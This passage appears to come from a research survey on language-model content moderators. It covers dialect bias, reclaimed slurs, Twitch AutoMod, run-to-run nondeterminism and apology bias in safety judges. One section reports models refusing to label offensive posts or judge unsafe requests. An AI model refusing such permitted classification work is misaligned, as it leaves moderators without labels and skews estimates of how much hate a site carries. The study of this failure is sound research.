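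Yang's 2026 study avoids some of these problems. It tested ten other reward models on the reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten, pairing both versions of each problem with the same correct answer. Eight models had a clear average preference, but its direction depended on the subject. Across all ten, algorithm problems scored higher in mainstream English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in AAE. The difference for mathematics was too small to distinguish from chance, and all the effects were small (Cohen's d of at most 0.25).

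These results are evidence against a uniform penalty on AAE, but they concern the dialect of the question, not the reply. If a reward model scores every answer to an AAE question slightly lower, the best answer still gets the highest score. A preference between two replies to the same question is more likely to influence what a chatbot learns to write, and Yang's test doesn't measure that.

The preference can also change during training. A reward model from the research institute Ai2, built on a basic Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored mainstream English an average of 0.41 points higher than AAE. Another in the same family, built on that Llama model after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, scored AAE 0.19 points higher. A developer who has tested one version for dialect bias would therefore need to test the next.

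## Reclaimed slurs in posts by gender-queer writers

The writer's identity often changes the right verdict on a post that contains a slur, whereas dialect, which can hint at that identity, rarely does. A slur names a group and expresses contempt for it, but a reclaimed slur usually expresses no contempt, as when a lesbian calls herself a "dyke". Outsiders can also use a slur harmlessly, for instance to quote or condemn someone else's use of it, but they have fewer ways to do so.

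A moderator given only the text sometimes has a clue to whether the writer belongs to the group being discussed, such as the phrase "some of us" in a joke about that group. Most short posts contain no such clue, and praise that includes a slur, like the template sentences about 125 groups, could equally well come from an insider or an outsider.

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models judge posts in which gender-queer writers use reclaimed slurs, and whether telling the models who the writer is helps. "Gender-queer" is the paper's umbrella term for people whose gender identity falls outside social norms, including transgender and non-binary people.

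### Eight slurs in 109 sentences

The researchers started from three million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They picked out tweets that used a slur without apparent contempt and that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, rated highly toxic. Replacing the slur with a blank gave them 109 templates, such as one about how important "intergenerational [slur] friendships" are. They filled each blank with eight terms in turn, ranging from "queer", which many people now use neutrally, to words that remain taboo.

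Six gender-queer annotators judged the posts, two for each combination of template and slur. They scored each post twice, first assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets (the in-group) and then assuming the author did not. They rated 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an outsider.

Part of that gap comes from the instructions. The annotators' definition of harm had eleven criteria, and nine of them, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, applied only to outsiders. A post by an in-group author counted as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. The percentages therefore reflect how the annotators applied a rule that already favoured in-group authors, and are weaker evidence of how gender-queer people would have judged the posts without it.

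The explicit rule is still useful for testing a prompted moderator, because the models received the same definition. A model that was told the author was in the in-group and still flagged a harmless post was misapplying a written policy.

### Three prompts

Dorn and colleagues tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models from 2023: GPT-3.5, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and a small model from Mistral. The language models scored each post's harm from 0 to 1 under three prompts. The first contained the definition and the post. The second added a sentence stating whether an in-group or out-group member had written the post. The third also included four worked examples, each with an author's identity, a post, a score and an explanation.

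The table shows F1 scores for detecting harmful posts. The text-only score for GPT-3.5 on in-group posts is calculated from its precision and recall. The last row shows the score of a hypothetical program that flags every post, given the overall shares of posts that annotators judged harmful.

| Model | In-group: text only | In-group: identity | In-group: identity and examples | Out-group: text only | Out-group: identity | Out-group: identity and examples |
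|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Flag everything | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

No model given only the text could have done well on both halves of the table, because the label of roughly two-thirds of the posts depended on the author. A single verdict on such a post had to be wrong for either the in-group or the out-group author. GPT-3.5 found 97% of the harmful in-group posts, but only 18% of its flags were correct. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models implicitly treat every writer as an outsider.

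The second prompt is a fairer test because it tells the model whether the author belongs to the group. This helped GPT-3.5 somewhat with in-group authors but did not help Llama 2. Both models became stricter with out-group authors, and each then flagged about 80% of those authors' harmful posts. So Llama 2 used the information about the author only to flag more posts.

The out-group scores look much better than the in-group ones, mainly because most out-group posts were harmful. About 80% of the flags on out-group posts were correct, which is roughly what random flagging would achieve.

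The worked examples produced the largest gains for in-group authors, but not for every model. Llama 2 improved from 0.30 to 0.53 without missing more harmful out-group posts. GPT-3.5 seems to have become more lenient in general, since it caught 53% of harmful out-group posts, down from 80%. Mistral got worse on in-group posts. The third prompt added examples and explanations together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of seeing four solved cases. In Kumar and colleagues' Reddit study, an instruction to think step by step made little difference by itself, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the examples.

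More context also made the models' scores depend less on the particular slur. Dorn and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted each score from the slur alone. With the text-only prompt, the slur explained at least 19% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The percentage for the models fell with each addition to the prompt.

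### Posts that reveal their author

For 464 posts, both annotators agreed that the text itself indicated an in-group author. Dorn and colleagues report that every model did worst on these posts, with an F1 of at most 0.24, and take this as evidence that models fail to use such textual clues.

The scores are low largely because few posts in this subset were harmful. Every recall figure published for the subset is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. Mistral's score of 0.24, the highest, came from catching 5 of the 15 and wrongly flagging about 21 other posts.

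The false positive rate doesn't have this problem. The next table shows estimates of this rate for the harmless posts in the subset, calculated from the published precision and recall. The figures are approximate, and the one for GPT-3.5 with examples is a range because its published precision and F1 are inconsistent.

| Model | Text only | Identity | Identity and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 35% | 15–22% |
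| Llama 2 | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| Mistral | 28% | 11% | 5% |

The text-only rates are still very bad compared with those of Perspective, the older classifier, which wrongly flagged only about 18% of the same posts. But the models' rates seem to have been at least as high for in-group posts as a whole, so the study doesn't show that clear signs of in-group authorship made the models err more often. The context in the third prompt also helped far more than the F1 scores suggest. It cut Llama 2's wrong flags by two-thirds, although the model still missed 4 of the 15 harmful posts.

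### Hard posts and few annotators

All these rates probably overstate how often the models would flag ordinary posts by gender-queer writers, because Dorn and colleagues kept only tweets that Detoxify had rated highly toxic, and other models are likely to misjudge many of the same ones. The selection did not fully determine the results, since swapping in new slurs changed the posts. Detoxify itself wrongly flagged only about half of the harmless posts in the subset of 464. The sample still allows comparisons between prompts, because each model was given the same posts with every prompt.

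The substitutions may also have produced some test posts that no in-group member would write, because a writer who calls a colleague "queer" might never use one of the harsher words in the same sentence.

The annotators were also not always members of the group a slur targets. Four of the six answered a survey about themselves. All four identified with "queer", but only two with "dyke" and one with the main slur for transgender people. In a later interview study, one trans participant regarded the f-slur as belonging to gay men, and so considered trans people outsiders to it. An instruction that treats "LGBTQ+" as a single in-group would not account for these differences.

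Dorn and colleagues report high agreement between annotators for in-group authors, with identical scores in 83% of cases and a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement, which is common when most posts are harmless, so 83% agreement should give an ordinary kappa well below 0.80. The researchers may have used a version that gives partial credit for near misses, since "uncertain" was one of the three options. They also removed 88 cases in which one annotator chose "harmful" and the other "not harmful", so the models were tested on the clearer cases.

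Agreement was much lower in the interview study. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 each with the f-word, the n-word and the b-word ("bitch"). Six to nine members of the relevant community annotated each set. They were asked whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech if its author was in the in-group, and if its author was in the out-group. Alpha was only 0.17 to 0.20 for in-group authors. For out-group authors, it was about 0.25 for the f-word and b-word and slightly below zero for the n-word.

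These annotators had no detailed definition of harm, and many of the posts came from hate-speech datasets, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But the difference suggests that much of the agreement in the first study was due to its definition and its choice of posts. Members of the same community can read a slur differently, and six annotators can't represent everyone it targets.

Chance and colleagues found support for the idea that moderation software scores posts as if the writer were outside the group a slur targets. They compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed the author was Black and 0.14 when they assumed the author was not. The difference between the two gaps was small and in the other direction for the b-word, and almost zero for the f-word.

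### Definitions and newer models

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave the same 300 posts to newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and small open models from the Llama and Gemma families. The models had to classify each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Annotators had labelled about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have that accuracy. No system did better than this baseline when the prompt didn't define the two terms.

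Adding definitions to the prompt raised the F1 of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 and lowered that of Llama 3. The longer prompt also told the models to assume an in-group author, as the annotators had done, while the shorter prompt did not. Some of the gain may therefore come from this instruction, although Chance and Chang describe the changes as the effect of the definitions.

All the systems did worst on posts containing the n-word, where their agreement with the annotators' majority was mostly below chance. But the annotators agreed with each other no better than chance on whether the slur was reclaimed in those posts (an alpha of −0.025), so these mismatches are weak evidence that the models misclassified the posts.

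ShieldGemma, a Google model, takes a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the probability fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For posts with the n-word, it fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 0.15 and 0.13. F1 for detecting reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but much of the improvement came from the model becoming more lenient. A platform that added such a statement to its policy would restore some harmless posts but also let more abuse through.

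### The case for flagging slurs anyway

Even a model that applied the in-group rule perfectly would need to know whether the author belongs to the group, and anyone can claim an identity in a profile. If a platform told its moderator to excuse slurs from in-group members, harassers would soon learn to claim membership in their profiles, and the people they attacked would suffer for it.

The best default depends on who is likely to be writing. If in-group authors write a share s of the posts containing a slur, the annotators' rates in the first study imply that the share of harmful posts is

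0.155s + 0.824(1 − s).

On a general platform where insiders write 20% of posts containing these slurs, 69% of the posts would be harmful, compared with 22% in a queer community where insiders write 90%. Half would be harmful if insiders wrote about 48%. That threshold is likely to be higher in practice, because the templates came from tweets chosen for their lack of contempt, and real outsiders are probably more hostile than these rates suggest.

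This is an argument for flagging slurs on a general platform but being more permissive in a community whose members use them about themselves. A prompt can describe the community without identifying any individual. But outsiders can still enter the community. In 2021, attackers flooded the chats of Twitch streamers they had chosen by demographic group.

The alternative is to infer each author's identity. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, 2026) organised a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in tweets. Some tasks also provided the author's biography. One entry, described in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026), used a language model to estimate from the tweet and biography how likely the author was to be LGBTQ+. Chance and colleagues oppose this kind of prediction because it supports surveillance. A platform that keeps such estimates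 has a list of people who may be gay or transgender, some of whom have told nobody, and better verdicts on slurs do not seem to justify keeping one.

### Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod, a moderation tool on the live-streaming site Twitch, shows what can happen when a system relies heavily on particular words. As far as public descriptions show, it isn't a prompted moderator. Twitch launched it in 2016, years before platforms could prompt a general language model to moderate, and Engadget's *Twitch uses machine learning to moderate your stream chats* (2016) described it as a mix of machine learning and language processing. Streamers choose categories and strictness levels but can't supply their own policy.

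Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent more than 107,000 comments to private test streams on Twitch. With AutoMod's discrimination filters at their strictest, Twitch blocked 22% of the hateful comments and 16% of the harmless ones. When the researchers took 110 hateful messages that had got through and replaced the names of groups with slurs, Twitch blocked all of them.

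Twitch's guidelines allow otherwise prohibited words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" when the intent is clear. To test this, Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write positive, educational or neutral sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool, flagged 89.5% of them at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. One flagged sentence was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". The phrases were mostly not slurs, so the results are better evidence that AutoMod reacts to sensitive words than of how it treats reclaimed slurs.

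A flag from AutoMod doesn't have to be final, because the tool holds a message until the channel's moderators accept or reject it (Twitch, *Moderators are the sword. Now AutoMod is the shield*, 2016). The moderators may know the sender, while a model reading a single message can't. In a fast live chat, though, a reply that appears several minutes late is little better than no reply, and a small channel may have nobody to check the queue.

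Shukla and colleagues also gave Twitch's guidelines, including the exception for empowering use, to seven open language models. On a balanced sample of 10,000 comments, the models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful ones, compared with 24% for AutoMod. They didn't run the models on the sentences GPT-4o wrote, so it's unclear whether the models would apply the exception.

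## Models that decline to label offensive text

A prompted moderator can also fail to give a verdict. Developers train general language models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to classify a hateful post contains much of the same language as a request to write one. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, asked eight open models whether each of 11,315 tweets was antisemitic. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, sometimes replied that it could not create content that might promote antisemitism, although the researchers had only asked it to classify the tweet.

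### Refusals, blocked requests and unusable replies

Some providers run a separate filter that rejects a request before the model processes it, so a label can be missing even though the model did not refuse. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), researchers submitted the question "How do I hunt down a human?" for OpenAI's o4-mini through Microsoft's Azure service. Azure's filter blocked the question before it reached the model and returned an error, which the researchers recorded as a refusal.

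Filters can block harmless text too. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) put up to 1,024 encyclopedia entries into a single prompt. The provider of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, rejected every prompt with 1,024 entries without indicating which passage was to blame. The filter for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, let one prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row. A platform that puts many comments into one request to save money could therefore lose the labels for all of them because of a single comment.

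Operators can sometimes turn off the filter that blocks offensive text. According to *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (2024), Google let users of Gemini Pro choose among four filter levels, including no blocking. The researchers kept the default level and excluded blocked texts from the model's scores, so their results reflect both the model and its filter.

In other cases the model replies, but software can't extract a label. Kumar and colleagues had this problem with Llama 2 when they asked it for toxicity ratings in JSON format. They found no valid JSON in 56% of the replies and badly encoded JSON in another 12%, and attributed the failures to hallucination. Their counts support this explanation. Llama 2 gave usable ratings for 1,936 of the 5,000 non-toxic comments and 1,831 of the 5,000 toxic ones, or 39% and 37%. If refusals had been the main cause, the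 gap would probably have been much wider. (The counts imply that 38% of all replies were usable, although the paper also gives the figure as 32%.)

Patel and colleagues separated several of these causes. Their prompts asked for an explanation, a summary and a final yes or no. The table shows the four models with the highest rates of invalid replies, averaged over five prompts.

| Model | Invalid replies | Most common problem |
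|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.3% | Answers such as "Ambiguous" |
| QwQ 32B | 5.0% | Replies that exceeded the length limit, often by repeating themselves |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | Refusals |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.6% | Answers such as "Ambiguous" |

"Ambiguous" may be the best answer for some tweets. The human annotators could look at attached images and replies, which the models didn't have, and Patel and colleagues agreed with some of the model outputs that said more context was needed. A platform could send these tweets to a person, whereas QwQ's endless repetitions need a technical fix.

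### How often models decline

Few studies measure how often models refuse to label posts, and even fewer break the rate down by target group. *Eureka* (2024), a comparison of large models by Balachandran and colleagues, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude models and Llama 3.1 405B refused many toxicity detection prompts. These models' accuracy varied widely with the group a text was about. Differences in refusal rates between groups could have contributed to those gaps, as could wrong labels.

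Other researchers mention refusals mainly as an obstacle. Fasching and Lelkes don't say how often Mistral Large refused to score sentences containing slurs. If the model skipped the harshest sentences about some groups, its average scores for those groups are based on different phrases than its averages for the rest.

Malik and colleagues tried Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, but dropped it because its refusals hindered their analysis. They used four other models, which they told not to write "I cannot". This may have prevented some refusals, but a model that has to answer may guess instead.

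The most detailed recent figures come from a related task, judging whether other models responded appropriately to safe and unsafe requests. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three candidate judges on requests in English and ten African languages, and retried each failed judgement up to three times. The table shows the share of judgements that still failed.

| Judge | Safe, English | Unsafe, English | Safe, African languages | Unsafe, African languages |
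|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 62.9% | 10.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

Azime and colleagues stopped the test of Fable 5 early because so many judgements failed. Their figures combine refusals by the model with blocks by its provider, so they don't show which part of each system was responsible. The judgement fails either way, but an operator would need to know the cause to fix it. Gemini's failure rate on unsafe requests was seven times as high in the African languages as in English, so a test in English alone would have underestimated its failures in those languages.

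Even if a company's models often fail in one test, its other models may still do ordinary moderation work. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, to label 1.25 million comments from news sites. They excluded any discussion thread with a missing label, but at most one thread was excluded because the models didn't reply. The difference may be due to the models, their filters or the material. News comments are mostly mild, and even the toxic ones are usually insults, whereas *AfriGuard* includes requests for help with fraud and violence.

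Indirect evidence suggests that models refuse more often when a post names a social group. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite offensive posts without the hate. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, refused 3.7% of the posts in one dataset but 32.5% of those in HateXplain, which contains many more names of social groups. The researchers suspect that these names caused the extra refusals. However, the datasets differ in other ways, and a model might refuse to rewrite a post that it would agree to label.

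Refusal rates also depend on how researchers recognise a refusal. A search for "I cannot" would wrongly count "I cannot find anything hateful here" as a refusal, when it is a verdict. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, combined a search for such phrases with a small model acting as judge. When people checked 500 of the supposed refusals, they found that 27% contained a real answer. Most of the errors that affected the study's results came from two models that tended to write long, hedged replies, so the method made those models seem more reluctant than they were.

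### How missing labels bias results

Suppose researchers use a model to estimate what share of 1,000 posts is hateful, and 200 of them are. The model declines to label 100 of the hateful posts and 20 of the harmless ones, and labels the rest correctly. If the researchers leave out the unlabeled posts, they will find 100 hateful posts among 880, or 11%, instead of 20%.

In general, if π is the true share of hateful posts, a is the share of hateful posts that the model declines and b is the share of harmless posts that it declines, the share among the labelled posts is

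π(1 − a) / (π(1 − a) + (1 − π)(1 − b)).

This equals π when a and b are the same. Random formatting errors therefore reduce the amount of data but don't bias the estimate, while refusals triggered by hateful language make a site appear to have less of it than it does. The effect can be large. When Fable 5 was used in English, unsafe requests made up 60% of the cases it received but only 37% of those it judged.

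Dropping unlabeled posts does less damage when models fail to label them for a mix of reasons. For one comparison, Patel and colleagues kept only the 8,555 tweets with valid replies. This removed 25% of the tweets that weren't antisemitic and 22% of those that were, so the antisemitic share barely changed, from 17.3% to 17.8%. But the remaining tweets may have been easier to classify than average, since a model is more likely to answer "Ambiguous" when a tweet is hard to classify. That would make every model's accuracy look better than it was.

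The loss also grows with the number of models. None of the eight gave an invalid reply more than about 15% of the time on average, but their invalid replies together removed almost a quarter of the study's tweets. Using one common set of tweets for all of its analyses would have left only about 62% of them.

Yue and Vance lost far less data, dropping 198 of 13,665 threads from a smaller sample because Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes answered without choosing one of the options. About 9% of the comments in the dropped threads were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the rest, a difference too small to change the overall rate noticeably. The dropped threads were also longer, averaging about 11 comments compared with 4.5 in the threads that remained, because a long thread offers more chances for one label to be missing. A study of long discussions could therefore lose much of its data even if few labels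 were missing.

Researchers can report a range instead of guessing the missing labels. In the invented set of 1,000 posts, the model labelled 100 hateful and declined to label 120. If all its labels are right, between 100 and 220 posts are hateful, or 10% to 22%. This range is wide but includes the true share of 20%.

### Dropping, flagging or reviewing

A platform must decide what to do with every post, including those the model declines to label. Suppose the model in the invented example also makes mistakes, flagging 90 of the 100 hateful posts it labels and 39 of the 780 harmless ones. The table shows how the results depend on what the platform does with the 120 posts the model declines.

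| Treatment of the declined posts | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers drop them | 70% | 90% | 5.0% |
| The platform leaves them up | 70% | 45% | 4.9% |
| The platform removes them | 76% | 95% | 7.4% |
| People review them without error | 83% | 95% | 4.9% |

A published recall of 90% would therefore be misleading for a platform that left declined posts up, because the platform would catch only 45% of hateful posts. Harassers could also learn which words make the model refuse and add them to a post to keep it online.

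Of the 120 declined posts here, 100 are hateful, so counting refusals as flags would usually be correct. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) tests a method that generates 100 replies to a user's request and uses the share of refusals as a toxicity score. The researchers found it accurate but far too slow for practical use. However, their requests were addressed to a chatbot, and developers want chatbots to refuse toxic requests. When a model is moderating posts, a refusal may only mean that the post contains a sensitive word.

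The advantage also shrinks when hateful posts are rare. On a site with 10,000 comments a day, of which 2% are hateful, the same model would decline to label 100 hateful comments and 245 harmless ones. If the platform removed them all, 71% of the removals would be mistakes. These mistakes would probably most affect people who quote abuse to report it or who use reclaimed slurs, and the platform would have no explanation to give them.

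In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on memes and counted refusals as flags. The model refused to process 144 of 487 memes (30%), including a common picture of a laughing Leonardo DiCaprio and a harmless joke about India since independence.

The paper presents its main results as covering the 343 memes that GPT-4o mini didn't refuse to label, but the published counts add up to 487. If the refusals were counted as "hateful", the model gave only 73 of the 217 hateful verdicts, and the other 144 were refusals. The 104 false positives would then be weak evidence of how well the model understands memes, because many of them could be refusals.

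Selvanayagam and Kurti also sent the image from each refused meme without its text. The model again refused half of the images, and they attributed the other refusals to the text. However, they had also replaced the classification prompt with a request to analyse the image. The new prompt, the combination of image and text, or chance could instead explain why the model answered the second time.

Human review is the safest way to handle declined posts if a platform can afford it. On the site with 10,000 comments a day, reviewers would check 345 more each day, most of them harmless. They would also see a large share of the worst material, although sparing people from it is one reason to automate moderation.

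A better prompt can reduce the number of posts that need review. Patel and colleagues wrote one with five steps, which include checking for sarcasm and quotations and deciding whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 0.07% of the time with this prompt. The steps may have made it clearer that the task was to analyse a tweet, not write one. The prompt also raised every model's F1, so answering more often doesn't seem to have made the models less accurate.

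Repeating the request helps in some cases. When Patel and colleagues ran six of their models 30 times on each tweet with some randomness, they got at least one valid reply for every tweet. But a majority vote means little if 28 of the 30 replies are refusals. Fable 5 also failed on most unsafe requests even after several retries.

An operator can also pass declined posts to a second model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed on only one of 928 unsafe requests in English. But models differ in how strictly they label the same text, so the platform would apply a different standard to its most offensive posts. Using a single model that rarely refuses avoids this. A developer who controls the model can choose one without refusal training, as OpenAI did for the grader in its rule-based rewards.

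## Eleven safety judges: repeated runs and superficial features

A moderator may give a different verdict when it reads the same post again. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) measured how often this happened with 11 language models used as safety judges, which assess whether a chatbot's output is harmful. They also tested whether features unrelated to safety, such as an opening apology, could change a verdict.

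Each judge read a prompt and two chatbot answers, then chose the safer answer or "Tie". The test set had 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts in five areas of harm. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest concerned sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Trained annotators had also compared the answers in each pair.

The judges agreed with the annotators on 62% to 71% of the pairs. This may understate how well the judges did, because the instructions differed. The annotators had a detailed definition of safety that the judges' prompt didn't include. If two answers were equally safe, the researchers encouraged annotators to pick the higher-quality one but instructed the judges to answer "Tie".

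### Different verdicts at temperature 0

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score z(i), and software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T), summed over all possible tokens j.

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a moderator has a 60% chance of answering "flag" and a 40% chance of answering "leave". Two runs would disagree 48% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the chance of "flag" rises to about 84%, and two runs would disagree about 28% of the time. At 0, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the answer should always be "flag".

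Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant set the temperature to 0 for all 11 judges and ran them more than once on the same pairs. Six judges changed fewer than 1% of their votes between runs, and Mixtral 8x7B changed none. But GPT-4o changed 3.1%, Llama 3 70B changed 4.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% (about 131 of the 2,303 pairs).

These changes mostly cancelled out when the researchers used the votes to compare two chatbots. A chatbot's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, moved by at most 0.6 percentage points between runs. GPT-4 Turbo's moved by 0.5 points. If 131 changed votes were each equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically be about √131, or 11 votes, which is also 0.5% of the total. Changed votes are therefore tolerable in an evaluation that reports only win rates, but not on a platform that moderates individual posts, where wrongly removing one user's comment doesn't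 make up for wrongly leaving up another's.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

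A server usually processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. This makes no difference if one token scores far higher than the others, but if "flag" and "leave" have almost equal scores, the rounding can change which one ranks first.

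Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, with the same prompt and at temperature 0, for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate speed test, the best version of the changed software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original.

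Rounding has fewer chances to change a one-word verdict than a long text. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding especially affects reasoning models, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning. The number and type of graphics processors can also change the output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) confirms that a temperature of 0 still doesn't guarantee identical answers.

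### Repeated runs on moderation labels

Choosing the safer of two similar answers is more likely to be a close decision than judging a single post. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023) tested ordinary moderation labels by having GPT-3.5 classify 3,481 social media comments several times as hateful or not, offensive or not, and toxic or not. At temperature 0, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.97 for "hateful" and 0.98 for the other two labels.

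Alpha equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), so it can be converted into the share of comments on which two runs disagree. The model's published precision and recall imply it labelled about 42% of the comments toxic. Two unrelated sets of labels with that share would disagree on 49% of comments, so an alpha of 0.98 means two runs disagreed on about 1%, or 34 comments. For "hateful", a label the model used much less often, the same calculation gives about 0.5%.

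When the researchers asked for a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, alpha fell to 0.95. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered it to between 0.90 and 0.92. They didn't try yes-or-no answers at the higher temperature.

More recent judges aren't all steadier. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether single chatbot replies were unsafe, scoring the same 600 replies three times at temperature 0. The verdict changed between runs for 0.5% of replies with GPT-4o-mini, 1.0% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.5% with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 4.8% with DeepSeek's chat model. When one of three yes-or-no verdicts differs from the others, two of the three pairs of runs disagree. DeepSeek's 4.8% therefore corresponds to an average disagreement of about 3.2% between two runs, close to the figure for GPT-4o in the older study.

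On a site with 10,000 comments a day, a 1% disagreement between runs would mean that the verdicts on about 100 comments a day depended on something like how busy the server was. Users could also exploit this by reposting. If a borderline comment had an even chance of removal each time, someone who posted it three times would have an 87.5% chance of getting it through at least once. Reusing the first verdict for identical comments would prevent this, unless the user changed a word.

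A platform that runs its own model can avoid most of the variation. In *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation*, González-Bustamante (2024) had language models label 1,000 Spanish-language tweets about protests as toxic or non-toxic. With the temperature at its minimum, OpenAI's models never fully reproduced their labels, while the open models he ran on his own computer did. This fits the explanation about batches, since nobody else was sending requests to that computer.

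Even so, the most accurate language model tested, an open one called Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, disagreed with the human label on 17% of the tweets. Running a model locally also avoids a provider's updates, which changed far more verdicts in the Reddit study than rounding does here.

### An apology, and a change of order

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used two tests to find out which superficial features influenced the judges. In the first, they compared an answer with a copy of itself that differed only in one such feature, for example an opening sentence in which the chatbot apologised and said it couldn't respond. The full original answer still followed. Since the content was the same, the correct verdict was "Tie". They measured each judge's net preference:

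net preference = share of pairs in which the judge chose the altered answer − share in which it chose the original.

They tested every pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apology was 97%, so it must have called the apologetic version safer in at least 97% of pairs. A judge could score 0 either by recognising the ties or by choosing each version equally often.

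This test exaggerates how much an apology would matter in practice, because even a slight preference can decide every comparison when two answers are otherwise identical. A person asked which of two harmful answers was safer might also choose the apologetic one.

The second, more realistic test compared answers from two different chatbots. The researchers calculated each chatbot's win rate, then added the apology to all of one chatbot's answers and measured how far its win rate moved. They did the same for the other chatbot and averaged the two shifts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the average shift was 15 percentage points. A chatbot that had won half its comparisons would win about 65% after the researchers added the apology to its answers, which were otherwise just as harmful.

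They also swapped the order of the two answers. The table shows the main results for all 11 judges. Positive numbers mean a preference for the apology or for the first answer, and negative numbers mean the opposite.

| Judge | Votes changed between runs | Agreement with annotators | Apology, identical answers | Apology, different answers | Order, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 71% | +66 | +6 | +18 |
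| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 66% | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | 62% | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | 1.6% | 62% | −49 | −8 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.5% | 68% | +39 | +1 | −12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0% | 65% | +40 | +5 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.1% | 70% | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 66% | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 67% | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 68% | +83 | +13 | −15 |
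| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 69% | +76 | +12 | −23 |

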